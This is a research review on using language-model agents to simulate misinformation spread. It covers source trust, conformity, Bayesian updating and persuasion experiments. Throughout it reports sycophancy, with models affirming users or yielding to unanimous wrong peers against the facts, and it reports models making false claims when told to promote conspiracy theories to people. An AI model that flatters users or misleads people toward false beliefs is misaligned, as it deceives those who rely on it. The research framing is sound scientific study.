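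| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 18.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.4 |

All six models could almost always identify the better source. GPT-6 Sol reversed its choice every time the histories were swapped, while Qwen3.8-27B's choice didn't change. GPT-5.4 made little use of the histories but responded strongly to whether the evidence was independent. Independence would matter for a rumour, because three neighbours who repeat a post by Marta's sister provide no more evidence than the sister alone.

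These figures can change with the test. GPT-6 Sol hardly responded to independence in the scenarios behind the table, but in another part of the benchmark, giving a second speaker a separate observation changed its choices by 42.3 points.

Models may also fail to use what they know about real news outlets. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports 670,000 trials in which 13 models changed their answers more in response to a source's popularity than to its reliability, though both effects were small. According to *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), the first paper's benchmark distinguishes misjudging a source's reliability from failing to use a correct judgement. In a simulation, adding a source's track record to the prompt could help an agent that misjudges the source, but it would not by itself help an agent that already knows the record and ignores it.

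### A different model, a different trust rule

Changing the language model can therefore change how a whole simulated population decides whom to trust. Suppose a health agency wants to know whether a fact-checking page would lose influence after publishing several errors, and it runs the same personas, network and posts on two models. If agents treat the page as the models treated the observers, those running on GPT-6 Sol would abandon it as soon as a rival had a better record. Those running on Qwen3.8-27B would trust it as much as before, even though they could all correctly report which page had made more mistakes. A research team that switched to a newer model halfway through a project might mistake the change in trust for a finding about the public.

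The prompt can change the rule too. Zhang and colleagues tested several additions to the prompt on three Qwen models, using all 500 scenarios. Restating the relevant facts just before the question raised the effect of swapping histories from 1.0 to 25.6 points in Qwen3.5-27B and from 4.6 to 13.6 points in Qwen3.6-27B. Arranging the same facts by source made no clear further difference. When the researchers also added a general instruction to consider each source's reliability, the quality and independence of the evidence, and the timing of events, the effect rose to about 65 points in both models. The effect never exceeded 0.6 points in the smaller Qwen3.5-9B.

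An instruction like this could make simulated readers look more sensible, but their attention to track records would then be an assumption of the simulation, like the confirmation bias that Chuang and colleagues wrote into their agents' prompts.

Nobody yet knows which of these models behaves most like people, because the benchmark had no human participants. People probably also differ from one another. An effect of 50 points in a human population could mean that everyone follows the better source some of the time, or that half always do and half never do. A rumour from a discredited page would spread differently in the two cases, because in the second it could keep circulating among people who never check the source. Researchers would have to give each participant several scenarios to tell the two cases apart.

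The test would be easy to run on people, with rumours and fact-checks in place of binders. If the human effect were 40 points, Claude Opus 4.7 would be better than GPT-6 Sol for simulating how people respond to a source's record, even though GPT-6 Sol makes fuller use of that record.

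## How language models respond to persuasion and group pressure

An agent's feed also shows how many neighbours hold a view and how strongly they argue for it. If Marta's sister, two cousins and a neighbour all insist that the onion works, the real Marta might change her mind because four people's experience is some evidence, or because she doesn't want to quarrel with her family. The second reason doesn't apply to an agent, but language models also change their answers in this situation, sometimes more readily than people do.

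### Sycophancy and conformity

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines sycophancy as a model's tendency to affirm a user's stance even when it conflicts with the facts or with sound judgement. The term is not settled, and *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) notes that one pair of researchers switched to "agreeableness bias" between two drafts of a paper. Conformity means changing an answer because others give a different one. Sycophancy and conformity are hard to separate in a simulation because neighbouring agents' posts usually reach the model in the same kind of message a user would send.

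People may conform because they treat other people's answers as evidence, which psychologists call informational influence, or because they want to avoid standing out, which is called normative influence. In Solomon Asch's 1950s experiments on judging the length of lines, participants repeated a wrong answer in about 32% of the trials in which everyone else in the room had already given it. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) adapts the test by showing a model the same wrong answer from seven earlier participants.

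*A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) has a model fill in a missing word many times, first alone and then after seeing other answers. A shift towards the group's word resembles informational influence if the model sometimes chose that word when alone, and is closer to normative influence if it never did. These labels describe the test and don't imply that a model feels social pressure. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* likewise attributes conformity in models to learned habits, such as treating an expert label as strong evidence, since a model loses nothing by disagreeing.

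A person who agrees with a rumour only out of politeness may still privately doubt it and never repeat it. Most simulations store one stance per agent, so they would record polite agreement and actual belief in the same way.

### How training could produce agreement

Developers usually train a chatbot first to predict text, then on examples of good answers, and finally on people's choices between pairs of answers. Researchers usually attribute sycophancy to the last stage. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises an analysis of Anthropic's preference data, in which people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs. A reward model trained to predict such preferences can learn to reward agreement for its own sake.

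Suppose a reward model adds 1 point for an answer it identifies as correct and 0.6 for agreeing with the user. A correct answer that contradicts the user scores 1 and a wrong answer that agrees scores 0.6, so training favours the correct one. But when the reward model can't identify the correct answer, the one that agrees with the user scores higher, so training favours agreement. A model trained this way might contradict a user who repeats a famous hoax but agree with one who repeats an unfamiliar rumour.

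*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) presents evidence that sycophancy arises mainly in the first two stages of training and that preference training plays a secondary role. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reports that earlier findings conflict. One team found sycophancy in models trained only to predict text, but a later test of OpenAI's models of that kind did not. In a comparison of 17 models, alignment training increased sycophancy, while larger size and training in reasoning strengthened resistance. So researchers can't assume that a population of agents would be less agreeable if it used a model without preference training.

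The same paper reports a rare comparison with people, in which responses across 11 models protected the user's self-image 45 percentage points more often than human responses did. In 48% of cases, the models affirmed whichever side of a moral conflict the user had taken.

### Abandoning right answers and correcting wrong ones

*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) tested whether conformity makes answers better or worse. Four small open models were given 2,500 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered, read the answers of six simulated peers and answered again. The peers were unanimously right, unanimously wrong or split. In the split condition, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one.

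The harmful revision rate is the share of initially correct answers that became wrong. The beneficial revision rate is the share of initially wrong answers that became correct. The table shows how each rate changed when the peers were unanimous instead of split:

| Model | Harmful revision, split → all wrong | Beneficial revision, split → all correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.1% → 95.5% | 55.6% → 98.2% |
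| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.8% → 79.6% | 44.0% → 59.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 51.7% → 61.3% | 24.4% → 39.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10.5% → 18.4% | 3.2% → 5.0% |
| All four | 15.6% → 62.9% | 32.7% → 51.5% |

Qu and colleagues conclude that models are much easier to mislead than to correct. Compared with a split group of peers, unanimously wrong peers made models 47.3 percentage points more likely to abandon a correct answer, while unanimously correct peers made them only 18.8 points more likely to correct a wrong one. But the right answer already had the most votes in the split group, so switching to unanimously wrong peers was a bigger change than switching to unanimously correct ones. The gap is much smaller when only the unanimous groups are compared. Models abandoned correct answers 62.9% of the time and corrected wrong ones 51.5% of the time. Some of that gap probably reflects difficulty, as the researchers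 acknowledge, since the questions a model first got wrong were likely to be harder.

How often a model changed its answer to match the group depended more on which model it was than on whether the group was right. Qwen adopted the unanimous answer almost every time, right or wrong, while Gemma rarely changed its answer. A rumour that everyone in Marta's circle repeats would probably convince her agent if it ran on Qwen but not if it ran on Gemma.

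Some of the apparent conformity was not a response to the peers' opinions, because the models still changed 25.3% of their answers when all six peers said they were unsure. Llama changed 44.0%. Researchers need the same control in a simulation, with neighbours who post but take no position, before they can attribute a change of stance to group pressure.

Wrong answers also converged. When the peers agreed on one wrong option, 56.8% of the initially wrong answers changed to it. In a simulation, this could turn various mild misconceptions into a single shared rumour, even if the number of wrong agents stays the same.

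Asking the models to reason step by step reduced harmful revision from 63.9% to 36.5% when peers were unanimously wrong, but it also reduced beneficial revision. Asking them to reconsider after seeing the peers' answers reduced harmful revision to 41.2%, and reduced beneficial revision from 52.7% to 33.4% when peers were unanimously correct. Both prompts made the models less likely to change their answers without making them better at telling good advice from bad. A researcher who adds "think carefully" to an agent's prompt may therefore make the agent less responsive to both the simulated rumour and the simulated fact-check.

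### When the group supplies false evidence

The peers in that experiment gave only answers, but Xu, An and colleagues (2026) added invented evidence in *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively*. They tested 13 models on 4,838 multiple-choice questions, first alone and then after a group of agents had argued for a plausible wrong answer. In some groups, the agents had no assigned roles. In others, one agent introduced the error, one supplied details, one stressed that everybody agreed, one posed as an expert, and one expressed doubts before agreeing.

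These are the error rates for six of the models when they answered straight after the discussion:

| Model | Alone | Group without roles | Group with roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 17.6% | 36.0% | 41.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 20.5% | 28.7% | 45.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 25.5% | 68.9% | 74.8% |
| GPT-4o | 26.0% | 56.0% | 64.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30.2% | 63.3% | 57.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.6% | 70.3% | 99.7% |

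Models often gave in to the group even when they knew the answer. On general knowledge questions, they were wrong only 9.4% of the time when alone, but a group without roles overturned 48.1% of their correct answers. Chuang and colleagues saw GPT-3.5 agents drift towards accuracy instead, but in their simulation every agent could change its mind, so the pressure from believers faded as the believers themselves did so. The groups in this benchmark never stop defending the error, which makes them more like a coordinated campaign than a circle of friends.

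Groups with roles had the largest effect at six agents. With nine or more, models made errors less often than when answering alone. Xu and colleagues suspect that a large, perfectly coordinated group triggers suspicion, but a group of nine also has to repeat some of the five roles, so size wasn't the only difference.

The researchers then tested whether the false belief would last. A program summarised the discussion, and the model answered again in a new conversation with only the summary. After a discussion without roles, 27.4% of GPT-5's correct answers turned wrong, but this fell to 3.0% when the model had only the summary. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share rose from 61.7% to 85.1%. Storing agents' memories as summaries could therefore weaken a rumour in a simulation that uses one model and entrench it in a simulation that uses another.

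The corresponding figures for groups with roles are inconsistent. GPT-5 reportedly lost only 1.7% of its correct answers, which could have raised its error rate from 17.6% to about 19% at most, but the reported error rate rose to 39.3%.

### The same choices for people and models

None of these benchmarks gave the same task to people. Mingmin Feng, Eric Hitz and colleagues compared models with people in a study published in *npj Complexity* in November 2026. A Russian news report, Век's *Как ИИ-агенты могут влиять на распространение идей в социальных сетях* (2026), describes their method. They reused two experiments, one in which 277 people assessed energy policies and one in which 284 people decided whether to switch to a new messaging app. Each choice came with information about other people, such as how many supported the policy or how many acquaintances already used the app. The researchers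 gave similar tasks to five language models. Overall, the models needed fewer examples of other people's choices than the human participants did before making the same choice.

The researchers used these results in a model of spread based on adoption thresholds. A threshold is the share of a person's contacts who must have adopted something before that person does too. A modest difference in thresholds can determine whether something spreads. Suppose everyone in a connected network has four friends, and one person adopts the app. If everyone's threshold is 0.5, nobody follows, because no one else has two friends who use it. If everyone's threshold is 0.25, the adopter's friends follow, then their friends, and eventually the whole network.

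To explore what might happen when AI agents join human networks, Feng and colleagues ran 155,520 variants of their model on 18 real friendship networks of American teenagers, replacing a growing share of the people with artificial agents. The final number of adopters rose with the share of agents, and even a fairly small share could make a difference. A misinformation simulation is the extreme case, because every member of the population is an agent. If the agents' lower thresholds for adoption also apply to rumours, such a simulation will make rumours spread too widely.

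That condition is uncertain. Choosing an app differs from believing a claim, and an app becomes more useful as friends join, so people have a good reason to copy their friends. The models also answered survey questions without interacting with anyone, so the spread was calculated rather than observed.

In *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert found that agents hardly changed their opinions until group pressure passed a threshold, then shifted sharply. The threshold differed between models. The belief layer by Akbar and colleagues allows only smooth shifts, so the choice between smooth and threshold-based belief change could determine whether a small group of dedicated rumour-spreaders looks harmless or dangerous in a simulation.

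Agents can also reach agreement without any arguments. ScienceAlert's *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to* reports an experiment by De Marzo and colleagues in which agents saw only a stream of simple choices. Groups of 1,000 agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet coordinated, and more capable models generally maintained consensus in larger groups. Using a more capable model might therefore make a simulated population more uniform.

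### Departures from Bayesian updating

Bayes' rule gives a standard for how far evidence should move a belief:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Marta's belief of 0.60 corresponds to odds of 1.5. If a fact-check like the one she reads is three times as likely to appear when a claim is false as when it is true, the ratio is 1/3, so her odds fall to 0.5 and her belief to 0.33. A pasta recipe is equally likely either way, so the ratio is 1 and her belief should stay at 0.60.

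In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) tested whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o follow this pattern by asking them questions with different kinds of evidence and recording their stated confidence. Supporting evidence raised confidence, as it should, but irrelevant evidence lowered it. On science questions, GPT-4o's average confidence was 92.5% with no evidence, 87.5% with evidence that conflicted with the correct answer, and 86.1% with a passage that belonged to a different question.

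GPT-3.5 sometimes became more confident when it should have become less so. On maths problems, misleading explanations raised its confidence from 74.0% to 93.1% while its accuracy fell from 7.8% to 2.3%. When science questions came with accounts of somebody reaching the right answer through a guess or a vague memory, its accuracy rose from 67.0% to 85.4%, so it was clearly using the answers, but its stated confidence hardly changed. In a simulation, an agent's stance might likewise change without a matching change in its stated confidence, and the agent could repeat a rumour without reporting any more belief in it.

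People don't follow Bayes' rule either, so these departures make a simulation less accurate only where they differ from people's. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) offers a possible remedy. The larger models it tested came fairly close to Bayesian updating by default, with predictable deviations that remained even when the prompt included an instruction to follow the rule. When the prompt specified a non-Bayesian rule and its parameters, large models shifted their answers in the right direction and by about the right amount. Researchers could use such prompts to give agents human biases, but they would first have to estimate the parameters from human data.

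### Beliefs that shift as text accumulates

Over many rounds, an agent's prompt fills up with posts, replies and memories. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied how such material affects models without personas. They asked each model for its position, had it talk or read, and then asked again. They also measured behaviour by giving the model a task in which its actions implied a position.

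After ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5's stated position had changed in 54.7% of cases, compared with 24.9% for Claude 4 Sonnet. When the other model used a deliberate persuasion technique and presented information, the figures were 72.7% and 27.2%. The two models differed much less in how often their behavior changed, at 43.3% for GPT-5 and 37.8% for Claude 4 Sonnet. A simulation that records only stated beliefs could therefore rank two models very differently from one that records what the models share.

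Stated positions shifted in the first few rounds and then levelled off, while behaviour continued to change. A rumour might therefore appear to affect belief but not sharing only because the simulation stopped too early.

Models also changed their positions after reading political texts, even when nobody was trying to persuade them. After reading texts of up to 80,000 words, Grok 4 changed its position on 27.2% of political questions, Claude 4 Sonnet on 18.4% and GPT-5 on 13.5%. GPT-5 changed the least of the three after reading but was the most affected by argument, so a model's resistance to argument does not predict how much reading will change its positions.

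### The model's leaning against the persona's

*Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues, 2024) provided some of the first evidence that a model's own leaning can override a persona. The researchers created 40 Republican and 40 Democratic agents and had them debate gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. They measured the model's own leaning by the attitude of another agent, which was told only "You are an American". That agent's attitude stayed the same during the debates, while the partisan agents' attitudes moved towards it.

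The same shift occurred when the researchers left the third agent out of the debate, and when two Republican agents talked to each other. The two Republican agents became more moderate, whereas like-minded people tend to become more extreme when they talk to each other.

The researchers then changed the model's leaning by training it on 2,000 examples, which they made by asking an agent with a political persona 100 questions and collecting 20 answers to each. The agents kept their original personas, but their attitudes now moved towards the new leaning. Because only the model had changed, this is strong evidence that its leaning caused the shift. The models are old (Mistral 7B in the training experiment and a version of GPT-3.5 in most of the others), but later research with newer models still finds that agents drift towards the model's answer.

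### Why the same agents can be stubborn and compliant

Models look too easy to influence in some of these results and too resistant in others. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) reports both tendencies in the same models, Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview. Making a choice increased a model's confidence in it and made the model less likely to change it. But the models also gave far more weight to advice that contradicted them than to advice that agreed, in a way that violates Bayes' rule.

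The prompt affects whether a model keeps its position or gives way. An agent can defend its earlier stance only if the prompt shows it that stance and not just the latest posts. When Xu and colleagues told GPT-4o to settle on an answer from its own knowledge before considering what others said, the share of correct answers that a group without roles overturned fell from 46.0% to 17.8%. In Suttle and Lillis (2026), *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, how persuadable models appeared when acting as judges also depended on whether they heard one advocate or two opposing ones. A feed with both a rumour and a fact-check is closer to the case with two advocates, so tests with a single persuader may predict poorly how agents respond to it.

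How easily a model is persuaded depends on the topic, because models have firmer default answers to some questions than to others. Suttle and Lillis cite earlier work in which models were easier to persuade on subjective questions than on objective ones, and larger models and models trained to reason were harder to persuade. The effect of topic also fits the way agents tend to abandon well-known hoaxes but, in experiments by Yu and colleagues, accepted invented claims and kept accepting them without their source.

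Models also differ in how easily they are persuaded, as the resistant and receptive profiles on ChangeMyView showed, and training can move a model from one extreme to the other. A group with roles overturned 99.5% of Llama 3.1 8B's correct answers before Xu and colleagues trained it only on examples of resisting a group, and 18.2% afterwards. But the trained model also abandoned 38.5% of its correct answers when the group supported them, apparently because it had learned to reject whatever others said. Adding examples of accepting good advice reduced that figure to 1.1%, and the model resisted false claims almost as well as before, with 21.5% of its correct answers overturned.

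A researcher can't fix these problems by choosing a model that is as persuadable as people on average. Its agents may still be too hard to persuade of hoaxes and too easy to persuade of new rumours, because the two errors can cancel out in the average.

### People who talked to a model about a conspiracy

In most simulations, language models also write the messages that agents read, so researchers need to know how people respond to model-written messages. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on this with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation with a model instructed to argue for or against the theory, and rated their belief again.

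With the standard version of GPT-4o, arguments for the theory raised belief by 11.9 points and arguments against it lowered belief by 12.9. The difference in size was not statistically significant, so arguments against the theory were not clearly more persuasive on average. In another of the experiments, however, arguments against a theory moved 16% of participants by at least 40 points, compared with 7% for arguments in favour.

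Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments reduced the increase in belief from promoting a theory to 4.6 points, while arguing against one still lowered belief by 11.0 points. The remaining increase shows that a model can mislead people with true statements by leaving out context or arranging facts to suggest a false conclusion. A simulated fact-checker that scores each statement separately would miss this.

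After the conversations that promoted a theory, the researchers told participants that the model had misled them, and a second conversation corrected its false claims. In the standard GPT-4o experiment, this lowered belief by 15.4 points, to 3.2 points below its starting level. Participants who had only heard arguments against their theory ended 12.9 points below their starting level. The gap of almost ten points suggests that the false claims may still have had some influence after the correction, but it doesn't measure that influence precisely because the two kinds of conversation were not identical. The correction also came immediately and revealed a deception, whereas a fact-check on a real platform usually comes later and from somebody else.

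### What people would post

In the fourth experiment, 1,272 participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. Each talked to one of four models. The table shows what happened when the models had instructions to promote the theory:

| Model | Conversations that followed the instruction | False claims | Change in belief (points) | Change in share who would post in favour (percentage points) |
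|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 | +8.8* |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 | +8.5* |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 | +4.1* |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 | −20.8 |

\* Not statistically significant.

Arguments against a theory had a much larger effect on posting. Across all four models, the share of participants who would post in favour of their theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2. Even participants whose belief had not moved in the intended direction showed this asymmetry. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public because sharing falsehoods can damage their reputation.

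This seems to conflict with evidence that people share claims they don't believe, but these participants had just spent a whole conversation on whether one claim was true. That may have worked like a strong accuracy prompt, which someone scrolling through a feed hasn't had. The participants' posts were also never published, for ethical reasons.

### A benchmark for simulated persuasion

Researchers could give agents the participants' starting beliefs and the same conversations, then compare the results with the human data. To match those data, the agents would have to reproduce the average change of about 12 points, the larger number of dramatic changes after arguments against a theory, the reversal after a correction, and the difference between belief and posting.

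The last of these would be a demanding test. Among people, changes in belief and changes in sharing correlated at .41 after arguments in favour and .34 after arguments against. The agents that Choi and colleagues tested tied sharing so closely to belief that arguments for and against would probably have nearly equal and opposite effects on their posting. That study correlated belief and sharing at a single moment, not changes in the two, so its figures aren't directly comparable with the human ones, but a replication with agents could measure both.

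The experiments also show which personal traits a persona might need. People who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while frequent users of AI were harder to persuade. Political identity, religiosity, race and age had no reliable association with how much people's beliefs changed. If a simulation of these conversations made Republicans or older people much easier to persuade, the human data wouldn't support that difference. But trust in AI may matter much less when the message comes from a relative or a newspaper.

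The benchmark covers only people who started out unsure, so it can't show how committed believers or firm sceptics would respond. It also measures the effect of long conversations. The models made an average of 35 claims in each, far more than a typical post contains.

### Refusals and polished prose

GPT-5.2 shows how refusals can distort a simulation. When instructed to promote a conspiracy theory, it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and declined to take part in another 15.6%. At those rates, if a researcher used it to play 100 people spreading a rumour, about 22 would spread it, 62 would argue against it and 16 would decline to take part. If the program counted every message from these agents as spreading the rumour, exposure to the rumour would appear to reduce belief in it.

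The size of an effect can depend heavily on how researchers treat conversations in which the model refuses its instructions or changes sides. When Costello and colleagues counted only the conversations in which the models followed their instructions, arguments against a theory shifted posting about three times as much as arguments for it. When they counted every conversation, the ratio was 28. The higher ratio describes what happens when somebody gives these models such instructions, but the lower one is more suitable for simulating people who spread rumours, because people who believe a rumour don't have a developer's safety training.

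Dropping the refusals doesn't fully solve the problem, since a model may refuse more often when a claim is very harmful or implausible, which would leave messages about mostly milder ones. It is safer to use rumours that people have posted and have the agents only read them. Where agents must write, researchers can check the stance of every message and report how many contradicted the agent's role.

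Messages that do follow the instruction may be too elaborate. *Too human to model*, by Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell, raises the concern that agents can be too expressive and detailed for a model that is supposed to simplify. For rumours, the more immediate problem is that the messages may not resemble what people write. Marta's neighbour posted "Trying this tonight!", while a language model in his place might write three paragraphs that describe a mechanism, cite a study and answer the obvious objection. Costello and colleagues cite evidence that language models persuade mainly by supplying large amounts of relevant information, so the extra detail could make a simulated rumour more convincing than a real one.

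Polished writing could make a fact-check more persuasive as well as a rumour, and nobody can tell in advance which would gain more. Researchers could test this by having a model rewrite real rumours and corrections, then showing the original and rewritten versions to people and to agents. If the rewriting changed agents' beliefs more than people's, that error would accumulate with every round in any simulation where agents read each other's posts.
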